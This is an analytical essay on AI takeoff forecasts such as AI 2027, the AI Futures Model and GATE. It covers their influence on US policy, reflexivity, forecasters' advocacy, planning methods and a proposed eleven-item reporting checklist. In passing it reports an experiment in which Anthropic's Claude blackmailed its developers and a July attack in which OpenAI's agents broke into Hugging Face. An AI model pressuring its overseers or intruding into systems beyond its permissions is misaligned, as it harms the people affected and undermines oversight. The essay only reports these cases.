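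Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, wrote *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* after the forecasters behind *AI 2027* moved their dates later. He claimed that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around an unsound idea. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry about the new dates, which suggests that Krishnan had taken the original date seriously. But Marcus names no policy that depended on that date, and competition with China had shaped US technology policy for years before *AI 2027* appeared. Some of the disappointment with the new dates also came from mistaking the forecasters' most likely year for their median.

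Lawmakers have talked about advanced AI without relying on takeoff models. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes members of a House committee at a June 2025 hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a bill, the AGI Safety Act, and Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of its own AI. Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed its developers. None of the quoted remarks mentions *AI 2027* or an arrival date.

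The alarm in Congress in September 2026 also had other sources. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) traces it to warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing and invited Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report began this line of forecasting. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), she was billed as an investigator of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

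### From reading a forecast to changing a decision

A forecast changes a decision if the person in charge would have chosen differently without it. Good evidence would be someone revising a plan and giving the forecast as the reason. The 2019 carbon price comes close to this standard, because the Congressional Research Service finds that the lower estimates played a role in repealing and revising several rules. But the administration may have chosen the price to suit the repeal.

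Events in November 2026 are the nearest equivalent for AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) attributes the surge of alarm that month to METR's report on Anthropic. In the same weeks, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies. In Congress, Lori Trahan added AI that improves itself to the catastrophic risks in her FRONTIER Act. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by about six weeks, to January. It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to build their successors (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*).

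METR's report describes the present and is not a takeoff forecast, although forecasters quickly used it to make one. The timing suggests it influenced some of these actions, but California's and Trahan's proposals must have taken time to prepare, and neither was law when it was announced. So far, incidents, measurements and insiders' warnings have had a clearer effect on policy than any arrival date forecast by a model. Forecasts may still have had an indirect effect, by leading people to look for AI that speeds up AI research before anyone could measure the speedup.

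### Forecasts that alter what they predict

A forecast is reflexive if people's reactions to it change the outcome. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses Moore's Law as an example. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed a steady trend in computer chips. The industry then planned around the trend, and companies that expected their rivals to keep up with it worked to keep up too. Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

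A forecast of early takeoff could help bring it about in the same way, by attracting investment or by convincing two governments that they are in a race. Marcus calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for the companies they warn about. Such a forecast could also delay takeoff if it leads people to slow down. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear which is larger.

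Reflexivity makes a forecast hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives by a certain date if nobody slows development, and 10 percent if governments do. If the forecast and other warnings create a 30 percent chance of a slowdown, the overall chance is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

The SAR then fails to arrive 55 percent of the time, and in about half of those cases governments had slowed development. Counting every non-arrival as an error would often penalise the forecaster for a warning that led governments to act.

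Forecasters can account for policy changes by publishing two forecasts, one that assumes a deliberate slowdown and one that assumes none, and scoring only the one whose condition came true. Climate scientists do something similar when they correct old temperature projections for the emissions that actually occurred. The AI Futures Project publishes only the forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown. Conditional forecasts are also more useful to officials than unconditional ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who know only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell whether a given action would change that chance.

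### Forecasters who also advocate

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* and that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation". By July 2026, the same group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying it is worth recommending what would be good even if "your audience is probably not going to listen". Lawfare, a law and national security publication, introduced the plan in a podcast as Kokotajlo's policy recommendation and noted that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

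In September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He gave his forecast in one sentence, in which he guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He then asked for much more transparency from AI companies and for them to move computing power away from AI research, for example by cutting its share from about half of their total to 10 percent.

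Six weeks later, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, moved their SAR forecasts to 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They argued that if the SAR date was right, it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development, because companies were not on track to make such a system safe and China could probably steal the method for training it.

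Forecasters who advocate a slowdown have a reason to prefer early dates, since a slowdown is easier to argue for if the danger is close. This preference could influence the many inputs they set by judgment, even if they are trying to be honest. The group moved its dates later in 2025, which is some evidence against this bias because the change weakened its case and pleased its critics. People who expect a disaster also naturally try to prevent it, and a forecaster who predicted one but recommended nothing would be harder to believe.

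These forecasters already wanted a slowdown before November, when their dates were later, so the new forecast can't be why they support one. It mainly changed how urgent they thought the policy was. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives reasons that depend little on the exact year. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than the US lead over China, so only an international agreement can provide enough time. More accurate arrival dates would not settle his disagreement with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

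Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The rule makes sense for company employees, but it doesn't cover independent advocates, and independence is difficult in a small field. RAND's own study acknowledges feedback from Cotra and Kokotajlo and discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft.

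### Three ways to plan

The simplest way to use a forecast is to plan for its median date. An agency that did this with Lifland's January 2026 forecast would have expected six years to prepare for an Automated Coder. In August, Lifland and colleagues still wrote that their timelines "haven't changed much", but by November he expected a more advanced system in 2027. The agency would have lost more than four of its six years in ten months. The senators who heard Kokotajlo's figure in September had even less time to use it.

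A forecast's central date is useful for decisions that people can easily revise every few months, but it is a poor basis for a law, a building or a treaty. Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions and forecasts of economic impact as the least robust kinds of signal, and trends in computing power and investment as among the most robust.

Planning for the whole range works more like insurance. If p is the chance of an early takeoff, L is the loss that a precaution would prevent, and C is its cost, the precaution is worth buying when

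p × L > C

An emergency plan that costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of losses in an emergency is worth having if the chance of that emergency is above 5 percent. In August, all three of the AI Futures forecasters gave at least a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by the middle of 2027, so they could agree on such a plan even though their medians were more than two years apart. The July letter in which over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated research follows this logic. Building that capacity costs much less than using it, and IFP, a think tank that assessed the letter, describes the request as building an option.

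The weakness of the insurance argument is that L is also a guess, and a large enough L can justify spending any amount. Sarma and colleagues make this objection and add that hasty regulation has harms that are easy to overlook, such as rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. An insurer would ask how much loss each precaution prevents. A plan that nobody could carry out prevents none, so its L is zero however bad the disaster.

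RAND's preferred approach is to plan for several scenarios and decide in advance what evidence would prompt a review. Military planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues think officials should treat rapid AI progress the same way. They also match the timing of a policy to its purpose:

- Security measures should respond when an AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, before a company releases it.
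- Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the timeline.
- Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, but governments have to build the systems that deliver it years earlier.

Two of their suggested triggers are an AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. If either appeared, people who expect a long wait should revise their assumptions. But Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed, partly because people disputed what each one meant.

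A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from one week in November, they would reach three weeks and set off the first trigger in about May 2027. A legislature that started then and needed 18 months to pass a law would finish too late if Lifland and colleagues are right about the SAR. Sarma and colleagues concede that waiting for evidence may be unrealistic on the shortest timelines.

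Officials can reduce this problem by preparing the slow parts of a response in advance. A legislature could grant the legal powers now but allow their use only after the trigger is met. The law could also require a named official, within 30 days of the trigger, either to announce a decision to act or to publicly explain why not. That avoids committing anyone to a response that may no longer fit.

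### A decision that holds and one that changes

Suppose a government is considering whether to make leading AI companies report every quarter how much of their research AI performs and how much faster it makes them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes public disclosure of this kind. If the median date for takeoff is the end of 2027, the government gets about four reports before then, and they may be its only reliable warning. If the median is 2035, it gets more than thirty, which would help forecasters estimate the returns to research and notice a stall. The reports are worth having in both cases, although with either date companies might have to give some of the information only to the government because it could help rivals. The date does affect how often companies should report, because annual reports would be enough for 2035 but far too slow for 2027.

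Now suppose the same government has a fixed sum for AI safety research. It can hire experienced researchers immediately, which buys 200 years of their work during 2027. Or it can pay for doctorates, which buys 400 years of work by new researchers, all of it from 2032 onwards. For simplicity, assume that the work done in 2027 counts in full and that work done after takeoff is worthless. If q is the chance that takeoff comes late enough for the new researchers to contribute, training is the better choice when

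400 × q > 200

so q has to be above 50 percent. With a median of 2027, q is below 50 percent and the government should hire. With a median of 2035, q is probably above 50 percent and it should train.

The median is a good guide in this example only because one option yields twice as much as the other. If the doctorates yielded 800 years of work, paying for them would be better whenever q was above 25 percent. Halstead's August forecast gave a 40 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after January 2030 and a 20 percent chance that it would arrive after January 2035, which suggests about a 30 percent chance of arrival after 2032. With the 800-year yield, a government that treated this milestone as its deadline should pay for the doctorates, even though Halstead's median was January 2029.

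## A reporting standard for takeoff forecasts

The choice between hiring researchers and training them depended on the chance that the Automated Coder (AC) arrives after 2032, and Halstead had not published that figure. Takeoff forecasters decide for themselves what to disclose, so planners have to guess at anything they need that forecasters leave out. Several other fields have written rules about what a modeller should publish.

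### What other fields require

The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) advised the US working group on updating the social cost of carbon. It proposed splitting the calculation into four modules (the economy and its emissions, the climate, damage, and discounting) so that specialists could check each one. It also recommended that modellers distinguish features based on evidence from those based on judgment, identify uncertainties they can't quantify, and release code that others can run and change. It recommended that the government update the estimate about every five years, with peer review, public comment and an independent scientific panel.

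President Trump disbanded the working group two months after the advice came out. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted much of the advice in 2023, when it used separate modules to produce its $190 estimate, and Resources for the Future built its GIVE model largely to carry out the recommendations. The standard therefore changed practice after six years, but it didn't prevent the next administration from withdrawing the estimate.

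The IPCC's 2010 guidance for its authors, by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues, gives fixed meanings to words about probability. "Very likely" means at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66 percent. A separate scale from "very low" to "very high" confidence expresses how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Takeoff forecasters could also report probability and confidence separately, because someone can put a 60 percent chance on an early takeoff and have low confidence in that figure.

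IPCC authors use these terms throughout their reports. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues found that people in 24 countries took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC's definitions. People understood the terms better when the numbers appeared beside the words.

In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and 20 colleagues (2020) responded to the use of models in the COVID-19 pandemic. They want modellers to examine their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, declare the values behind a model, avoid false precision and admit ignorance. To examine assumptions, they recommend varying everything uncertain at once, including the equations, which goes further than a table that changes one input at a time. The Open University of Catalonia (UOC, 2020) counted about 1,000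 supportive tweets and reported some criticism from modellers. The tweets show approval, but not whether anyone builds models differently.

The closest precedent for a takeoff checklist is EPIFORGE, a checklist for epidemic forecasts presented in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021). A steering committee drafted 20 items, and 46 modellers and users of models rated each from 1 to 10. Items stayed if they averaged 8 or more and were removed if they averaged below 5. The final 19 items include defining the forecast's target, saying whether the forecast was made before or after the events, sharing data and code or explaining why that isn't possible, comparing the results with a simple benchmark model, and summarising the uncertainty in nontechnical terms.

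The checklist was needed because reporting was often incomplete. *A systematic review and evaluation of Zika virus forecasting and prediction research* had found that only 43 percent of studies fully reported uncertainty. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* found that 22 percent of 1,338 papers shared their code and 25 percent shared their data, with little change between 2019 and 2021.

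It is less clear that EPIFORGE has helped. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, a review of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that 3 of 19 forecasting studies explicitly tested their models on later data not used to build them. *A systematic review of mathematical models for soil-transmitted helminthiasis control strategies* found that 7 of 42 studies of intestinal worms quantified uncertainty. Neither review compares studies from before and after the checklist, so they show only that poor reporting remains common.

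Pollett and colleagues point out that reporting improved in medical research where journals required a completed checklist. Most takeoff forecasts appear on blogs, where no editor can require one. Funders, and officials who want to cite a forecast, are best placed to insist on a checklist.

Sarma and colleagues want influential takeoff models to face "adversarial scrutiny comparable to that applied in climate modeling", intelligence forecasting and macroeconomics. They suggest attacking the core assumptions, publishing sensitivity analyses and comparing predictions with outcomes. Climate economics is a modest benchmark, since peer reviewers at *Nature* passed a paper whose results depended heavily on faulty data for Uzbekistan. Outsiders can stress-test only what a forecaster has published, so forecasters have to disclose their work before this scrutiny can begin.

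### A proposed checklist

The eleven items below are a proposal that no forecasting group has adopted. They draw on the requirements of these standards and on the failures that critics have found in climate and takeoff models. The example sentences, in italics, mostly describe Daniel Kokotajlo's August forecast or the three-number uplift formula with his median inputs. The survey in item 1, the chance of "never", the version numbers and the whole sentence in item 10 are invented.

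1. Define the target, the conditions and how people will know that it has arrived. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was vague enough that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make it testable before assessing it. The AC needs a visible sign too, because its definition depends on what a company would prefer. *"An Automated Coder has arrived when most engineering managers at a leading company say in an anonymous survey that they would rather lose all their human software engineers than AI coding tools. We assume that nobody deliberately slows development."*

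2. Mark each input as measured, elicited or guessed, and give its source and date. Readers otherwise mistake guesses and borrowed figures for evidence. *"Uplift today, 2x: guessed, between a trial that found 1.04x to 1.2x and a staff survey that reported 4x in April 2026."*

3. Include a sensitivity table that changes each input in turn and then changes related inputs together. It shows readers which guess to argue about. *"Raising today's uplift from 1.2x to 4x moves the date from May 2029 to September 2027, a bigger change than either of the other inputs makes."*

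4. Give separate results for rival equations, including one simple benchmark. Averaging them first can hide that the model contains two incompatible accounts of progress. *"With a constant doubling time, the AC arrives in May 2028. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, it arrives in February 2028, and if uplift levels off at 10x, it never arrives."*

5. Put the model's result beside the forecaster's own judgment, with the size of and reason for each adjustment. A reader who rejects one reason can then remove it. *"The full model's median is December 2027. Mine is November 2027, a month earlier because of how closely events have followed AI 2027."*

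6. Report both ends of the range and the chance of "never". Percentiles that count only the runs in which the milestone arrives make it look closer than it is. *"There is a 10 percent chance of an AC by January 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it takes until after April 2030, including a 3 percent chance that it never comes."*

7. Run the equations backwards and print the result even if it is embarrassing. An error that is invisible in the future may be obvious in the past. *"Run backwards, the formula gives an uplift of 1.2x for September 2025, when staff reported 1.25x, and 1.6x for April 2026, when they reported 4x."*

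8. Keep a dated log of revisions, and leave the old versions online. The authors of *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models* could not score most of the models they wanted to test because few modellers had published all their earlier forecasts. *"Version 5, 16 August 2026: the median moves from mid-2028 to November 2027. Version 4 remains available."*

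9. Make sure the published code produces every number and chart. The graph that most people share may otherwise show a curve that the model never used. *"Version 5 of the code produced every figure on this page, including the curve at the top."*

10. Name the outside reviewers, the funders and any policy the forecasters are campaigning for. Forecasters who want a slowdown, or who work for an AI company, can still be right, but readers should know. *"A reviewer who expects takeoff after 2040 ran the code, and we print her comments in full. Private donors fund us, and we campaign for a slowdown."*

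11. Say in advance what evidence would change the forecast, and by how much. This makes it harder to explain away a miss. *"The formula predicts an uplift of 3.3x in February 2027. If uplift is still 2x then, the AC will not arrive before November 2028."*

The sentence for item 7 shows why a backcast is worth including. The formula fits the first staff survey well but gives less than half the uplift reported in the second. Either the employees exaggerated in April or the formula is wrong about the recent past, and the forecast depends on which is true. A reader who saw only the date of May 2028 would not know about this conflict.

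The first item also affects what a forecaster should call the result. In EPIFORGE, Pollett and colleagues use "forecast" for a statement about what will happen and "projection" for what would happen under certain assumptions, such as no attempt to control an epidemic. By these definitions, a date that assumes nobody slows AI development is closer to a projection. Takeoff forecasters are unlikely to give up the word "forecast", so they should state the assumption in the same sentence as the date.

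### Auditing GATE and the AI Futures Model

Epoch AI's GATE and the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model are demanding tests for the checklist, because both groups already publish much more than most forecasters do. GATE's paper is more than 60 pages long, and most of it is technical. A policymaker should be able to find the checklist items without reading all of it, so the GATE column below is based only on the paper's overview, GATE's website, and the review by Ryan Greenblatt that Epoch AI published. GATE may deserve further credit for the paper's technical sections.

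| Item | GATE | AI Futures Model, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target and conditions | Partly. Users choose a scenario; Greenblatt wanted calendar years instead of years from a starting point | Mostly. It assumes progress as fast as is technically feasible, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the AC had arrived |
| 2. Labelled inputs | Mostly. Appendices give plausible ranges and justifications | Partly. The post explains the uplift inputs, but some sources are private or unpublished |
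| 3. Sensitivity table | Partly. Users can change inputs, but Greenblatt could not find the ones behind his disagreement | Partly. Readers can change inputs on the website |
| 4. Rival equations | Partly. Users can choose between two extreme assumptions about displaced workers | Mostly. Readers can see three methods separately, though these share the rest of the model |
| 5. Model and judgment side by side | Does not apply to a tool without a headline date | Yes. All three forecasters explain their adjustments |
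| 6. Both tails and "never" | Partly. The website includes a 95th-percentile scenario | Partly. The headline has 10th and 90th percentiles but no chance of "never" |
| 7. Backcast | Partly. The model matches present spending on compute, which sets a starting point but tests little | Partly. The post grades *AI 2027*, an older forecast |
| 8. Log of revisions | Promised. Epoch AI plans regular updates | Yes. Charts go back to 2021, and the post lists changes to the model |
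| 9. Matching code | Partly. Anyone can run the model online, though one of Greenblatt's runs never finished | Mostly. The model is online, and the post describes corrections to the code |
| 10. Review, funding, advocacy | Mostly. Epoch AI published a harsh review and a list of contributors | Partly. The forecasters admit possible bias and link to their policy plan |
| 11. What would change it | Does not apply to a tool without a headline date | Partly. Halstead names possible bottlenecks but no thresholds |

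The AI Futures Project deserves particular credit for disclosing its own confusion about item 1. Lifland and colleagues explain that before August, their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for political delay, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Comparisons between their August dates and earlier ones are therefore less exact than they look. Stating in each release whether the forecasts allowed for political delay would have prevented this.

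The forecasters' list of code changes includes a fix for a mistake that outsiders would have had trouble finding. The model had treated today's pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI, which was reasonable while AI contributed little. Once AI began to speed up research, this shortcut made the model predict an AC too early.

Their inputs are harder to check. Lifland raised two settings for research taste because of a then-unpublished evaluation from P-Zero Research, and Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift draws partly on a private figure from Greenblatt. Private evidence can improve a forecast, but readers should see which inputs depend on it. Halstead also disclosed that some of the model's input series had not changed since December 2025, although he had come to expect more spending on AI. A last-updated date beside each input would make this obvious.

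GATE does best on the tenth item, because Epoch AI published Greenblatt's comments even though he called some of the model's assumptions "fatal". He thought they were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", meaning AI that works faster or better than any person, and he suspected that no change of parameters would fix this. He also asked whether some parts of the model, such as the compute used to run AI systems, affected the results at all. If he is right about the assumptions, only a rival set of equations would reveal the problem, not a sensitivity table. Greenblatt acknowledges that he may have missed something, since he skipped or skimmed some sections in his three-hour review.

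Epoch AI offers two rival assumptions about labour. In one, workers displaced by AI move smoothly to tasks that AI can't do, and in the other they leave the workforce for good. The truth is probably in between, so showing both extremes is more informative here than a single compromise. The same approach would work for superhuman performance, with one version that caps AI at the human level and one that doesn't.

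Several of the gaps in the AI Futures column would take little work to fill. The forecasters already have the runs to state the chance of "never", and they could produce a sensitivity table from the same code. Setting thresholds for changing their minds would take more thought, but if they had done so earlier, they would have had one ready for METR's report in November.

### Rewriting a headline forecast

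The August update opens by telling readers that the forecasters' timelines "haven't changed much (they got slightly shorter)". This is useful to someone who remembers the previous dates. A version closer to the standard, for Halstead's forecast, could read:

> If AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, there is about an even chance that a leading company will have an Automated Coder, an AI it would choose over all its human software engineers, by the start of 2029. There is a 10 percent chance that it arrives by the start of 2027, and a 10 percent chance that it arrives after about 2050 or never. These are Brendan Halstead's judgments. The model alone gives a 70 percent chance by 2030, which he lowered to 60 percent because the model seemed overconfident. Two colleagues who use the same equations have medians of late 2027 and early 2030. The date depends heavily on how much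 AI already speeds up programmers, which is partly a guess. In a simple version of the model, lowering the assumed speedup from 4x to 1.2x delays the date by 20 months. The forecasters campaign for slower AI development.

This rewrite takes about a minute to read. It required no new research, because every number comes from what Lifland and colleagues published or from the simple formula. To complete it, the forecasters would add the share of runs in which the AC never arrives, the median under each of their three methods, and the result that would change Halstead's mind. The table, the backcast and the revision log can go on a linked page.

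The rewrite gives only the years for the late percentiles because no evidence supports specifying months. It also puts the colleagues' medians in the second paragraph, so someone who quotes only the first will leave out the disagreement between forecasters but keep the condition and the range.

### Objections to a standard

Readers and journalists may drop the caveats no matter what a forecaster writes. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, but Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't add a note near the top distinguishing their most likely year from their medians until 22 November. A standard can't prevent such confusion, but forecasters control their own titles and opening sentences, which are the parts people quote.

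In November, a journalist's headline was more careful than the forecasters' own. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the government technology site Nextgov that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Lifland and colleagues titled their post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omitting both "may" and the assumption that nobody slows development. Their summary includes that assumption and some probabilities, but a probability in the title would have conveyed the uncertainty better when the title was quoted alone.

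That summary also describes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as "likely" to arrive in 2027. An IPCC author could use this word only for a probability of at least 66 percent, but an ordinary reader might take it to mean 55 or 90 percent. Writing the number beside the word takes little effort, and research by Budescu and colleagues suggests that it reduces such misreadings.

The burden on small teams is a more serious problem. The AI Futures Project published its August update late, partly because implementing and documenting changes to the model took time. If documentation takes weeks, forecasters will publish less often or stop building models, and readers will have only offhand predictions from company executives. Large institutions could also use a long checklist to dismiss independent forecasters who lack the resources to complete it.

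A small team already does most of what is on the checklist. The remaining items are mostly by-products of running the model, and an AI coding agent can produce a sensitivity table or a backcast quickly. Outside review is the main exception because it takes someone else's time. Funders should pay for it, and for influential models they should fund much more than three hours. EPIFORGE lets authors explain why they haven't shared code or data, and a takeoff standard should allow the same for any item.

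The requirements should also depend on how people will use the model. Someone exploring how a chip shortage affects research needs little more than clear definitions, labelled inputs and working code. All eleven items matter when a forecaster publishes a date and asks a government to act on it.

A checklist could also make a bad forecast look trustworthy. Pollett and colleagues stress that EPIFORGE covers how to report a forecast and not how to make one, but other researchers have already turned it into a score. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, about diseases spread by *Aedes* mosquitoes, rated studies on nine criteria worth up to 2 points each and called any total above 15 "very high". A paper that scored 0 for validation and 2 for everything else would total 16 and earn the top rating for reporting without reporting whether its model's predictions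 were accurate.

For this reason, nobody should score forecasts by counting the items they satisfy on a takeoff checklist, or certify those that satisfy them all. The AI Futures Model satisfies more of them than most forecasts do, and it still did badly against METR's November estimate. Readers could see the miss because the model was fully disclosed, and they could not have seen it in a vaguer forecast. But disclosure did not make the model accurate, and only a record of correct predictions can show that a model is accurate.

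The last difficulty is speed. The National Academies recommended updating the social cost of carbon about every five years, while the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates by more than a year within three months. A forecaster who waits for outside reviewers may publish after the decision that the forecast was meant to inform. Research from the pandemic gives some idea of how haste affects reporting. *Following the science?* compared COVID-19 papers from the first wave with other medical research and found that the COVID-19 papers followed 71 percent of reporting guidelines on average, against 84 percent for the others. For randomised trials, the figures were 87 and 90 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Reporting got somewhat worse under time pressure, but it held up best in randomised trials, which have a long-established checklist.

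### A short version for urgent updates

Lifland and colleagues published their November forecasts five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They warned readers that the modelling might contain errors and invited corrections, which is good practice. An urgent update should also answer five questions:

1. What is the forecast, with its probability and conditions?
2. What was it before, and which piece of evidence changed it most?
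3. How uncertain is that evidence, and what would the forecast be at the low end?
4. Which conclusions does the evidence not bear on?
5. What have the forecasters not checked, and when will they publish the full version?

The fourth question matters because a surprise about one milestone can easily lead people to revise their forecasts of others. Tadepalli points out that METR studied the automation of AI research at one company. Its findings are evidence about when a SAR will arrive, but they can't show whether such an AI would soon outperform experts in every other field, which may require data that AI research does not supply. METR's report therefore gives people who expected progress to stall at that later step no reason to change their minds.

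For the November forecast, the short version might read:

> We now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could do all AI research without human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, the most bullish of us gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. We changed our minds mainly because METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and Anthropic has kept much of the evidence secret. Our methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. If METR's lowest figure is right, most of these dates are probably too early. We learned much less from the new evidence about when AI will surpass experts outside AI research. We wrote this quickly and have not had the modelling reviewed. We will publish a full version within a month.

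The forecasters would still have to replace "expect" with a probability and work out the date for the 1.3-fold case. If the full version is late, readers should treat the urgent one as out of date, and the forecasters should say so at the top of it.
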